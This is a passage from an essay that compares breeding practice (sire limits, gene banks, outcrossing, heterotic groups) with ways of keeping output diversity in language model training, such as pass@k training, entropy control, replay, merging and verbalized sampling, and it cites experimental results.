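The nearest counterpart in model training is to reward the best of several answers. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of eight answers has an average reward of $\mu + 1.42\sigma$, which is the usefulness criterion with a selection intensity of 1.42. A model can then increase this reward by producing answers whose rewards vary more, even if their mean stays the same.

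When answers are scored only as right or wrong, a model that solves a problem with probability $p$ has a $1-(1-p)^k$ chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts (pass@k). This depends only on $p$, so two models that are always right score the same, whether they produce one solution or twenty. The slope, $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, is the rate at which pass@k rises with $p$. With eight attempts, it is 3.8 at $p=0.1$ and 0.06 at $p=0.5$. Training for pass@k therefore concentrates on hard problems and puts little further pressure on problems that the model already solves half the time.

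Variety helps when the model can't reliably pick the right answer, because spreading its samples over the likely answers can raise pass@k even if pass@1 stays the same.

In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) generated up to 128 answers per problem, put them into random groups of $k$ and gave each group the reward of its best member. They later replaced the random grouping with an exact formula, which reduced noise. Policy entropy fell to a low level under ordinary training, but under pass@k training it stayed fairly high and began to rise after about 200 steps. Wrong answers also became more varied, as expected if the model spreads its guesses when unsure.

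The table gives results for Qwen2.5 models on a set of logic, arithmetic and other puzzles, as pass@1 followed by pass@k:

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 4.7% / 10.1% | 10.9% / 21.6% |
| Ordinary | 12.9% / 21.3% | 45.2% / 56.0% |
| Pass@k | 17.9% / 29.8% | 44.5% / 57.4% |
| Pass@k, then ordinary | 30.8% / 40.6% | 46.8% / 57.9% |

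Pass@k training seems to have led the smaller model to solutions that ordinary training missed. Much of the later improvement came from cryptography puzzles, where accuracy rose from 14.0% to 96.9% once ordinary training followed. The larger model reached 95.8% on these puzzles with ordinary training alone, so it had little to gain from more exploration.

The usefulness criterion in breeding and pass@k in language model training both give more weight to the best result than to the average one. They act on the same quantity when scores are graded. With right-or-wrong rewards, pass@k training mainly preserves the range of problems a model can solve, so a developer who wants several correct solutions to one problem needs another rule.

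### Limits on one sire

The simplest way to protect diversity is to limit how many offspring one male may have. The Fédération Cynologique Internationale, a federation of kennel clubs, recommends that no dog have more offspring than 5% of the puppies registered in its breed over five years. If one of ten unrelated bulls supplies half of the matings and the other nine share the rest equally, the effective number of bulls (one divided by the sum of their squared shares) is 3.6. Limiting the popular bull to 20% of the matings raises this number to 9.0.

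But such a limit ignores relatives. A breeder who has used a champion as much as the limit allows can turn to the champion's full brother. In the example with three candidates, a limit of 50% per animal still lets the breeder use the two sibs equally and leave out the third candidate, whereas a limit on mean coancestry can rule this out.

Limits on repeated outputs have a similar weakness. Deleting exact copies from a training set lowers the share of the most common text but leaves its paraphrases. Outputs can also be unique without being varied. In one of the drug-discovery tests by GX-Chen's group, where a language model proposed molecules, rescaled rewards increased the number of unique high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834. But the number of structurally distinct groups fell from 67 to 59, though this count varied considerably between runs. EVOL-RL's comparison with the nearest neighbour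 is a better safeguard because it also penalises close paraphrases.

Reinforcement learning often includes another limit that resembles a sire limit but can have the opposite effect. A sire limit caps an animal's share of the next generation, which holds back popular males. GRPO instead caps growth relative to the previous share, which mostly holds back rare tokens. It stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by more than a set ratio, typically 20%, since the current batch of answers was generated. A token at 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, but a token at 90% never reaches it, because that would require a probability of 108%. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that the limit mostly affects rare tokens. In one experiment in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025),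 raising the limit to 28% kept entropy from collapsing.

### Selection indexes and combined rewards

A selection index combines several traits into one score. In 1943, Lanoy Hazel worked out how to choose the weights for animals from the traits' economic values, their heritabilities and the correlations between them. In the running example from the theory section, selection on one trait lowered fertility because the two traits' breeding values had a correlation of −0.3. If the breeder knew both breeding values exactly, an index could hold fertility steady and keep 95% of the gain in the first trait. The loss is small because most of the variation in that trait is unrelated to fertility.

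A developer can combine rewards for accuracy, brevity and politeness in the same way. The same algebra applies, so if politeness has enough weight, the combined reward has no negative covariance with it. Both methods protect a trait's average level, but neither directly protects variance.

Suppose a language model can give three answers to a prompt, and each is scored on two goals. The first answer scores 10 and 2, the second 6 and 6, and the third 2 and 10. If the goals have equal weight, all three answers total 12. If the first goal's weight rises by 1%, the totals become 12.10, 12.06 and 12.02. Even with gaps this small, a model tuned with a weak KL penalty can put almost all its probability on the first answer. A selection index can also favour one type of animal, but breeders can still combine the strengths of different types by mating them.

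Breeders can also use independent culling levels, which set a minimum for each trait instead of adding the traits up in an index. Diverse Preference Optimization resembles this method because it first applies a quality threshold and then selects for rarity. An index usually gives more gain, since excellence in one trait can make up for a small fault in another. When the goal is variety, a threshold may be safer because it prevents a poor answer from being selected just for being rare.

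### Whether gain has to cost variety

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a close relationship between performance and lost variety. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without any entropy bonus or KL penalty. As training went on, performance $R$ and policy entropy $H$ followed

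$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model and the data. The factor $e^H$ is roughly the effective number of next tokens. Performance reaches its ceiling, $b-a$, when this number falls to one. A model that starts at 1.5 and drops to 1.25 has made half of the gain available to it. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the improvement came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

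The formula describes runs in which nobody controlled entropy, so it cannot show that performance rises because entropy falls. Jin's group tested this by measuring the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training and adding an entropy bonus whenever it fell below that level. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then returned to about its starting value. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems kept rising and ended higher than in a run without the bonus. This is strong evidence against a fixed trade-off between entropy and accuracy, although it comes from a single model.

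Lower entropy does not guarantee better performance either. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for their own confidence, which lowers entropy without using any information about which answers are right. Most of the base models improved for about 20 steps, largely because they followed instructions better, and then got worse, some to below their starting level.

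Hao and colleagues show that an update lowers entropy when it rewards a common correct token or punishes a rare incorrect one, and raises entropy when it rewards a rare correct token or punishes a common incorrect one. Gain and variety can therefore increase together for a while, as they do when breeders select for a rare favourable allele. But most batches consist mainly of common answers, so ordinary training usually reduces variety overall.

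Cui's group used this reasoning to limit the updates that reduce entropy most. Their better method raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics tests from 45.8% to 52.2%, according to the *Recipe* documentation for the training software verl. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead rescales all the updates so that those raising entropy and those lowering it cancel out. If the raising updates add up to 1 and the lowering ones to 3, the method multiplies the first by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, so that each totals 1.5.

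Xu's experiments also show how much the baseline matters. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the second column of the table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, and the third gives the share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Training method | Average accuracy | AIME 2024, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1% | 61.3% |
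| Fixed entropy bonus | 47.8% | 50.1% |
| Cui's better method on this model | 50.7% | 59.0% |
| Xu's balanced updates | 52.4% | 62.4% |

Changing GRPO to one larger update per batch raised accuracy by 4.6 points, nearly as much as Cui's method, although entropy still fell almost to zero. On a second model, the change raised accuracy more than Cui's method did. The fixed bonus eventually made entropy grow out of control, and the model then solved fewer problems in 32 attempts than models with almost no entropy. These results suggest that policy entropy is a poor measure of useful variety. A limit on mean coancestry has a firmer basis, because coancestry directly predicts inbreeding and the loss of heterozygosity.

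A fair test of whether gain requires a loss of variety compares two selection rules at equal gain or equal variety. Breeders compare gain at equal rates of inbreeding, and the early result of up to 60% more gain than truncation selection shows that truncation can waste a lot of variation. Lanchantin's group made a similar comparison by varying the KL penalty and sampling temperature of the ordinary methods. At any given quality of story keywords, their own method's output was at least as varied as that of the alternatives.

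In the example with three candidates, moving from the unrelated pair to the best shares at $\lambda = 4$ raises gain and lowers relationship. Beyond that point, the breeder can reduce relationship further only by using the third candidate more and accepting less gain in the next generation. Over many generations, later gains can make up for some of that sacrifice, as they did in the 50-generation simulation, because the variance it saves supports later selection. A developer who stops after one tuning run gets none of those later gains, so the extra variety a rule keeps has to be worth the lost gain to the people who use the model now.

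## Variation kept outside the selected population

A better selection rule slows the loss of variation, but it cannot restore an allele that a herd no longer carries. To recover one, a breeder needs a source that the selection has not affected, such as frozen semen, an unrelated breed, a wild relative or a line deliberately kept separate. Language model developers can similarly use saved models, human-written text and models with a different training history. These sources differ in how much unwanted material they bring back with the missing variation, and in whether breeders or developers can separate the two.

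### Gene banks

The US national gene bank has more than a million samples from over 64,000 animals, the oldest from the late 1940s (USDA Agricultural Research Service, *Old Bulls Bring New Genetic Benefits To Light*, 2023). The samples include semen from two Holstein male lines that had disappeared from commercial breeding. Dechow, Liu and colleagues used this semen to fertilise eggs from elite modern females, producing seven bulls and eight heifers (*Reconstitution and modernization of lost Holstein male lineages*, 2020). In DNA tests, the bulls scored about the breed average for total economic merit, high for fertility, near average for fat and protein, and below average for udders and build.

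That is a good result for sons of bulls from the early days of artificial insemination, but their elite mothers explain part of it. A calf gets half its genes from its mother, so if she is as far above the breed average as the old bull is below it, the calf should be about average. The heifers later gave as much milk as other Holsteins born in the same year, according to the USDA Agricultural Research Service.

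Reviving a male line restores little of the breed's overall diversity. A great-grandson in the male line carries the old bull's whole Y chromosome but, on average, only an eighth of his other genes, unless breeders plan the descendants' matings to keep more of those genes. The Bullvine, a dairy breeding website, reported in spring 2026 that it had found no formal programme for these lines at the main US Holstein organisations.

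The French record is longer and covers a whole breeding scheme. In the 1980s, breeders of the Abondance, an Alpine dairy breed with about 48,000 cows today, crossed it with Red Holsteins. They later wanted the original type back, so they used stored semen from Naif, a bull born in 1977 whose family no longer produced breeding bulls, to breed 33 more calves between 2004 and 2009. Jacques, Leroy and colleagues (2023) followed his descendants in *Reintroducing genetic diversity in populations from cryopreserved material*. Naif was about one genetic standard deviation below the other bulls of that period in total merit. His grandsons were only 0.07 standard deviations behind other bulls' grandsons, and still 0.2 ahead in reproduction, which breeders had hardly selected for in earlier decades. Among animals born in 2017, inbreeding averaged 8.0% in the descendants of his second use and 8.7% in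 the rest.

On an index of dairy merit, the bull Naif was about 17 points below the other bulls, but the cows chosen for him were 13 points above the other cows. Offspring inherit half of each difference, so the cows should have offset about three quarters of his deficit. Only 25 of more than 4,000 cows were mated to him, so the breed lost little by not mating those cows to better bulls. A breeder who used old semen on a large scale would soon run out of exceptional cows.

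Naif was also more heterozygous than most of the later bulls, and more heterozygous bulls should have more varied offspring. His sons varied more than the sons of other bulls in total merit and dairy merit but less in reproduction, although Jacques and colleagues describe all three variances as larger.

The value of old bulls depends heavily on the breeding goal. The Dutch Holstein gene bank has semen from 5,457 bulls. Geneticists calculated that, under optimum contribution selection with a strict limit on genetic similarity, adding these bulls to the candidates would raise the next generation's merit by 0.6 standard deviations on the total merit index and by 1.74 on fertility. With a loose limit, they would add nothing to total merit but still raise fertility by almost 0.4. Modern bulls are already strong in the traits breeders have selected for, so old ones are most useful for traits that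 selection neglected or harmed. A simulation in *Impact of the use of cryobank samples in a selected cattle breed* (Leroy, Danchin-Burge and Verrier, 2011) fits this pattern. Stored semen improved a trait that selection had been pushing down, but only when breeders also made major changes to the scheme.

### Saved models and replayed data

A saved copy of the base model is the counterpart of a gene bank, and it stores variation much better. A sperm cell carries half of one bull's genes, and a breeder needs a cow to use it. A model file holds the whole model, which takes up 14 gigabytes for 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, and a developer can copy it exactly any number of times. The developer can also tune a fresh copy with a different reward, whereas a cattle breeder who wanted to start again from the herd of 1960 would have to repeat decades of selection.

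A base model lags behind its tuned descendants, as an old bull lags behind his. In the Olmo 3 comparison, a judge almost always preferred the tuned models' stories. Breeders make up for this by mating the old bull to elite cows and selecting among the calves, which can combine his rare alleles with current genetic merit. A developer who simply goes back to the base model recovers the good answers that tuning removed, but also the bad ones, and loses everything that tuning gained.

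Averaging the weights of a tuned model with those of an earlier checkpoint partly returns the model to its earlier state. In 2025, Xingyu Dang and colleagues averaged the latest checkpoint with an early one in models that were losing pass@k during supervised fine-tuning. This recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and also improved single-attempt accuracy. The result is strong evidence that an earlier checkpoint can restore useful variety with very little downside, at least for mathematical reasoning.

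Averaging a tuned model's weights with those of an earlier model works differently from crossing. A calf inherits intact copies of only some of the old bull's alleles, so breeders can select the calves that got the useful ones. Averaging changes every weight at once and produces a single model rather than varied offspring. The developer can make and test several mixtures, but they differ only in the proportion of the earlier model.

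Another way to use an old source is replay, in which the developer mixes some of the base model's training text into tuning. OpenAI did this in 2022 when it trained InstructGPT, an early model tuned to follow instructions, and found that it reduced the decline on standard language tests. Those tests measure skill rather than variety. Replaying web pages trains a model to continue web pages, but the loss of diversity appears in its replies to users, and a model can keep a broad distribution in one setting while having a narrow one in another. Breeding has no equivalent problem because an animal has the same genome in every setting.

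### Crosses with other breeds and wild relatives

Dog breeders have used outcrosses, matings with another breed, to replace a single faulty gene. All purebred Dalmatians used to have two copies of a mutation that raises the uric acid in their urine, which can cause bladder stones. Breeders could not fix this by mating Dalmatians with each other. In 1973 the geneticist Robert Schaible mated a Dalmatian to an English Pointer, which had normal copies, and then bred the descendants back to Dalmatians, picking puppies in each generation that still carried the normal gene. Many Dalmatian breeders objected, and the American Kennel Club did not open its register to the descendants until 2011.

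Each generation of breeding back to Dalmatians halves the Pointer's share of the genome. After five generations, an average of 1.6% of the genome comes from the Pointer, plus the stretch around the selected gene. The puppies look like Dalmatians and have normal uric acid levels, but elsewhere in the genome they are hardly more varied than other Dalmatians.

Restoring variation across the genome takes several outside animals, and breeders must keep breeding from their descendants. The Norwegian Lundehund, a small dog with six toes on each foot, has almost no genetic variation left and often suffers from a serious intestinal disease. In the 2010s Norwegian breeders began crossing it with related Nordic breeds. Each generation of breeding back to pure Lundehunds restores the breed's appearance but also removes half of the new variation, a trade-off that Schaible largely avoided.

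Wheat breeders have also brought in variation from other species. Bread wheat arose roughly 10,000 years ago when cultivated wheat crossed with a wild goat grass. Very few goat grass plants contributed to the cross, so bread wheat inherited only a small sample of that species' variation. Since the 1980s CIMMYT, an international wheat and maize research centre in Mexico, has repeated the original cross with many different goat grasses. The resulting plants, called synthetic wheats, yield poorly, so breeders cross them with modern varieties and select among the offspring. In 2019 Umesh Rosyara and colleagues found that about 20% of the lines in CIMMYT's international yield trials had synthetic ancestry.

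A useful gene brought in from outside can also make a crop more uniform if breeders use it widely. Wheat breeders around the world used a piece of a rye chromosome that gave resistance to stem rust, a fungal disease. In the late 1990s, a strain of the fungus appeared in Uganda that could overcome this resistance. All the varieties that relied on the rye gene became vulnerable at the same time, as American maize had in 1970.

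The nearest counterpart in model training is data from a source that has not been through the same tuning, such as human writing or the outputs of unrelated models. The clearest measured case is the Instruct line of Olmo 3, which regained part of its lost diversity from a broader set of examples. Karouzos and colleagues therefore advise developers who want varied outputs to take examples from several models with different training rather than from one or two teachers. Like outcrossing, outside data brings in variants that the population lacks. But a developer has much less control over which features of a new text the model picks up than Schaible, who could keep one Pointer gene and discard nearly everything else.

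### How much real data is enough

Conservation biologists have a rule that one migrant per generation is enough to stop a small population from drifting far from its neighbours. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, by the biologist Giorgio Gilestro, applies this rule to models that train on their predecessors' outputs. In this theory, each new model learns from $n$ samples of its parent's output and $m$ samples of real data. The theory treats outputs as distinct items, such as facts or types of answer, and assumes that the new model reproduces each item exactly as often as it appears in the training sample.

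Diversity is the heterozygosity $H$, the probability that two outputs differ, and $H^*$ is its value in the real data. Two outputs of the new model can differ only if they trace back to different training samples. If both of those came from the parent, they differ with probability $H$. If at least one is real, they differ with probability $H^*$ on average, because drift does not change the expected frequency of any item. Diversity stops changing when the new value equals the old one:

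$$H_{eq} = H^*\,\frac{m(2n+m-1)}{n+2nm+m^2} \approx H^*\,\frac{2m}{2m+1}$$

The approximation holds when real samples are a small minority, and it does not depend on $n$. One real sample per generation keeps two thirds of the diversity and ten keep 95%, whether the parent model supplies two hundred samples or two million. Animals carry two copies of each gene, so one migrant per generation counts as two samples and keeps 80%.

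Diversity takes longer to approach this equilibrium level when the training set is larger. With 200 inherited samples and ten real ones, a population that starts away from equilibrium gets halfway there in about seven generations. With two million inherited samples and the same ten real ones, it takes about 66,000. Drift in such a large sample is so slow that a dozen rounds of retraining would remove almost none of the average diversity, even without real data.

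Rare items need far more protection than the average suggests. An item that makes up a fraction $p$ of the real data appears in a batch of $m$ real samples with probability about $1-e^{-mp}$. If one real sample in 10,000 contains the item, a batch of 10,000 has only a 63% chance of including it. Choosing the real data carefully helps a lot. In one of Gilestro's simulations, with 1,000 items divided into ten topics, real data on a single topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items. The same amount spread over all ten topics preserved 7%.

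Small networks that generate sequences lost diversity more slowly than the formula predicts, because they gave some probability to items absent from their training data. In one of them, more real data kept helping up to 40% of the sample, the highest share tested, whereas the theory predicts little further benefit beyond a few percent. An image generator lost diversity faster than predicted because it overproduced its most common outputs. It started with thirty kinds of handwritten digit and after fifteen generations drew only one. A share of 10% real digits preserved all thirty kinds. In the theoretical model, about half that share kept 95% of the diversity.

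The formula covers drift only, and a preference signal changes the conclusion. Suppose that two answers are equally common in the real data, and that in each round selection doubles the odds of one of them among the inherited samples before the real samples are added. The last column of the table shows how much diversity remains in the long run under this selection, leaving out drift:

| Inherited samples | Real samples | Diversity kept under drift alone | Diversity kept under selection |
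|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 67% | 2% |
| 200 | 10 | 95% | 18% |
| 2,000,000 | 10 | 95% | 0.002% |
| 2,000,000 | 100,000 | Almost 100% | 18% |

Under selection, the variety that remains depends on the share of real data, not the amount, because a larger sample weakens drift but not selection. Ferbach and colleagues proved a limit for retraining on people's favourite outputs that also depends on the proportion of outside data. A developer who tunes on preferences and relies on the rule of ten real samples would therefore lose nearly all the variety that the rule seems to guarantee.

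Breeders have the same problem with imported animals. The one-migrant rule assumes that a migrant's descendants breed as often as the rest of the population. If the descendants score lower on the breeding index, selection removes the migrant's alleles, which is why Naif's contribution depended on good mates.

### Merging models

Merging, the closest that model development comes to mating, builds one model out of several trained ones, usually by averaging their weights. Gilestro trained three copies of a small language model to specialise in list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic respectively, and then merged them. With half a billion parameters, the best merged model answered 65% of all the questions correctly, compared with 59% for the best specialist. With 7 billion parameters, the figures were 87% and 81%. In this case, merging, like mating, combined abilities that were split among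 the parents.

On harder tasks, the averaged 7-billion-parameter model scored 41%, no better than the best specialist. Keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the right one scored 50%. Averaging dilutes an ability that only one parent has. Gilestro compares this to the engineer Fleeming Jenkin's 1867 objection to Darwin that if offspring were a blend of their parents, each cross would halve a rare advantage until it vanished. Mating is so good at preserving rare variants because real inheritance passes alleles on whole, a property that weight averaging lacks.

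Merging can also do serious damage if it is repeated. In a longer experiment, three lineages of a 1.5-billion-parameter model each learned one new skill per generation for six generations, in different orders. Every lineage also practised its old skills on stored examples. The table gives the final accuracy, averaged over the six skills:

| Merging rule | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 80% |
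| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged model | 79% |
| Merge up to the second generation, then stop | 79% |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor, three generations back | 66% |
| Always merge with a model from another lineage | 27% |

Compulsory merging with other lineages did no harm for three generations, and then accuracy collapsed from 65% to 27%. Conflicting answer formats explain part of the damage. Some skills required "yes" or "no" and others "1" or "2" for the same kind of choice, and a merged model cannot follow both conventions. But when Gilestro moved the conflicting skills to the start or the end of training, the collapse did not move with them and came later in the sequence of generations in both cases. Gilestro could not determine from these experiments whether the cause was the length of training or the number of skills already learned.

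The ancestor rule in the experiment merges a model with an earlier version of itself, much as breeders use a seed bank to cross a plant population with its own stored ancestors. This did much less harm than merging with another lineage, because the ancestor had not learned any skill differently from the current model. It still ended 14 percentage points below never merging, because the ancestor lacked the three newest skills and each merge weakened them. This fits the pattern of Dang's result only if developers return to an earlier checkpoint as an occasional correction, not in every generation.

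Biologists see a similar failure, called outbreeding depression, when they cross populations that have adapted in incompatible ways. Breeders cannot easily predict it, but developers can ask both models the same questions before merging them and compare their answers. In 39 pairs of specialist models, the pairs that disagreed more often also tended to lose more accuracy when merged, with a rank correlation of 0.45. The distance between the two models' weights did not predict the loss. These experiments measured accuracy and did not test whether merging also makes answers to a single open-ended request more varied.

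### Populations kept apart

A breeder can protect variation within a species by keeping separate lines, because each line loses a different part of it. If $k$ unrelated lines become uniform by chance, together they still have a fraction $1-1/k$ of the original heterozygosity. A single line would keep none, two would keep half, and ten would keep 90%.

American maize breeders divide their inbred lines into heterotic groups, select within each group and sell crosses between groups, mainly to raise yield rather than to preserve variation. Each inbred line carries some harmful recessive alleles, but lines from different groups usually carry them in different genes, so the hybrid has a working copy of almost every gene and yields far more than either parent. In 2015 Justin Gerke and colleagues analysed DNA from two maize populations that Iowa researchers had selected for decades for the quality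 of the hybrids between them. Variation fell steadily within each population while the two became more different from each other. Simulations showed that genetic drift alone could account for most of the loss.

Specialist models that a developer trains separately and then merges resemble the heterotic groups used in maize breeding. Farmers buy new hybrid seed every year because a hybrid's offspring are uneven and yield less, and breeders return to the pure lines to make the next cross. In the experiment where accuracy collapsed, each merged model became the parent of the next generation. A developer could instead merge the specialists only to make the copy that users receive, and continue training the unmerged specialists. This would avoid using merged models as parents, the step that did the harm, but nobody seems to have tested it over many generations.

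Farmers can also mix varieties in one field. In 1998 and 1999 Youyong Zhu and colleagues worked with thousands of farmers in Yunnan, China, who grew a valuable sticky rice that was very susceptible to blast, a fungal disease. The farmers planted rows of it between rows of resistant hybrid rice. Sticky rice grown this way had 94% less severe blast and yielded 89% more than sticky rice grown alone. By the end of two years, the farmers had stopped spraying against blast. This worked mainly because most spores from an infected plant landed on resistant neighbours and died there.

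The language-model counterpart would be a set of different models whose outputs end up in one another's training data. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* tested such sets and, as described earlier, found that a single model did best at first but four did best over ten rounds. The single model led because it could learn from all the text instead of a share of it, and its lead lasted up to three rounds with one model family and up to two with another. Sixteen models started worst but then improved. When the models had 350 million parameters instead of 125 million, sixteen did best over ten rounds, because a larger model working alone deteriorated faster.

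Replacing 10% of the generated text with original text in each round helped the single model most. This reduced the advantage of using several models, but the best number of models hardly changed. Raising the sampling temperature to 2.0, which makes outputs much more random, badly hurt the sets with many models, because those models already received varied text from one another and the extra randomness mostly added errors.

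In every round of these experiments, the researchers pooled all the generated text, shuffled it and divided it among the models again. An error could therefore reach every model, so the results do not depend on the mechanism that protected the rice. The models were also not separate populations in the way that heterotic groups are. The researchers attribute the benefit to models learning more from other models' text than from their own. A simpler possibility is that when sixteen models share the text, each trains on a sixteenth of it and so moves less from its original state. The smaller training sets probably contribute to the benefit, though follow-up tests suggested that they could not fully account for it.

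A mixture of models can still protect users, much as the mixed field in Yunnan protected its crop. If people consult several models whose mistakes are independent, a single flaw misleads only some of those people. The models must really differ, though. The 15 models from three companies mostly compared time to a river, so consulting several of them would give a user little variety in metaphors.

### Asking a tuned model for several answers

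Verbalized sampling assumes that the tuned model can still produce varied replies, whereas the remedies described so far assume that variety has been lost and has to come from elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues proposed the method along with their account of typicality bias. A user who wants a joke about coffee asks for five jokes and the probability of each, then picks one. If the user asked for only one joke, the most typical reply would be the most typical joke. The preference for typical replies does less harm when the user asks for a set with probabilities, because the most typical reply is then a varied set.

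In creative writing, verbalized sampling raised diversity to 1.6 to 2.1 times the level under ordinary prompting, without reducing factual accuracy or safety. More capable models gained more. In a test on Tülu 3, another open family of models, the preference-optimised model retained about a quarter of the base model's diversity with ordinary prompts and about two thirds with verbalized sampling. Verbalized sampling therefore recovered slightly more than half of the lost diversity.

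The probabilities that verbalized sampling asks a model to state may not matter much. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), verbalized sampling did no better overall than a plain request to list all the answers. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 90% of them when a plain prompt allowed it up to 50 answers, and 69% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 89% and 79%. These results suggest that most of the benefit comes from asking for several answers at once, but they do not refute the gains in creative writing, since listing known answers is a different task from writing poems.

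Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their Olmo 3 measurements that developers cannot solve the loss of diversity at inference time, when the model is already in use. Their evidence is narrower than this conclusion, because the change they tested was switching off the models' reasoning. They compared separate answers to the same prompt and did not ask for several answers in one reply.

The two findings are also compatible because they come from different measurements. Separate answers are independent draws, so the model can give the same one each time. In a list, each item is conditioned on the earlier ones, so the model can avoid repeating them. If a tuned model gave the same five jokes whenever anyone asked for five, each user would see five different jokes, but a million users together would still see only five. Measuring variety within one list would therefore overstate the variety across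 users. A fair test would draw one joke from each of many lists and compare those jokes with independent samples from the base model.

Breeders know from the Bulmer effect that variation can be hidden without being lost, and the Illinois maize researchers tested for hidden variation by reversing selection. Verbalized sampling is a similar test for language models. If changing the request produces good answers that the model almost never gave before, tuning had made those answers improbable without removing the model's ability to write them.

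The evidence suggests that much of the variety is hidden, but it doesn't show that all of it is. In tests by Springer and colleagues, tuned models still produced less variety than base models even when they wrote several stories in one reply. Some of what remains missing may be bad answers that aren't worth recovering. The rest would have to come from outside the tuned model, and a saved copy of the base model is the most complete source a developer has.
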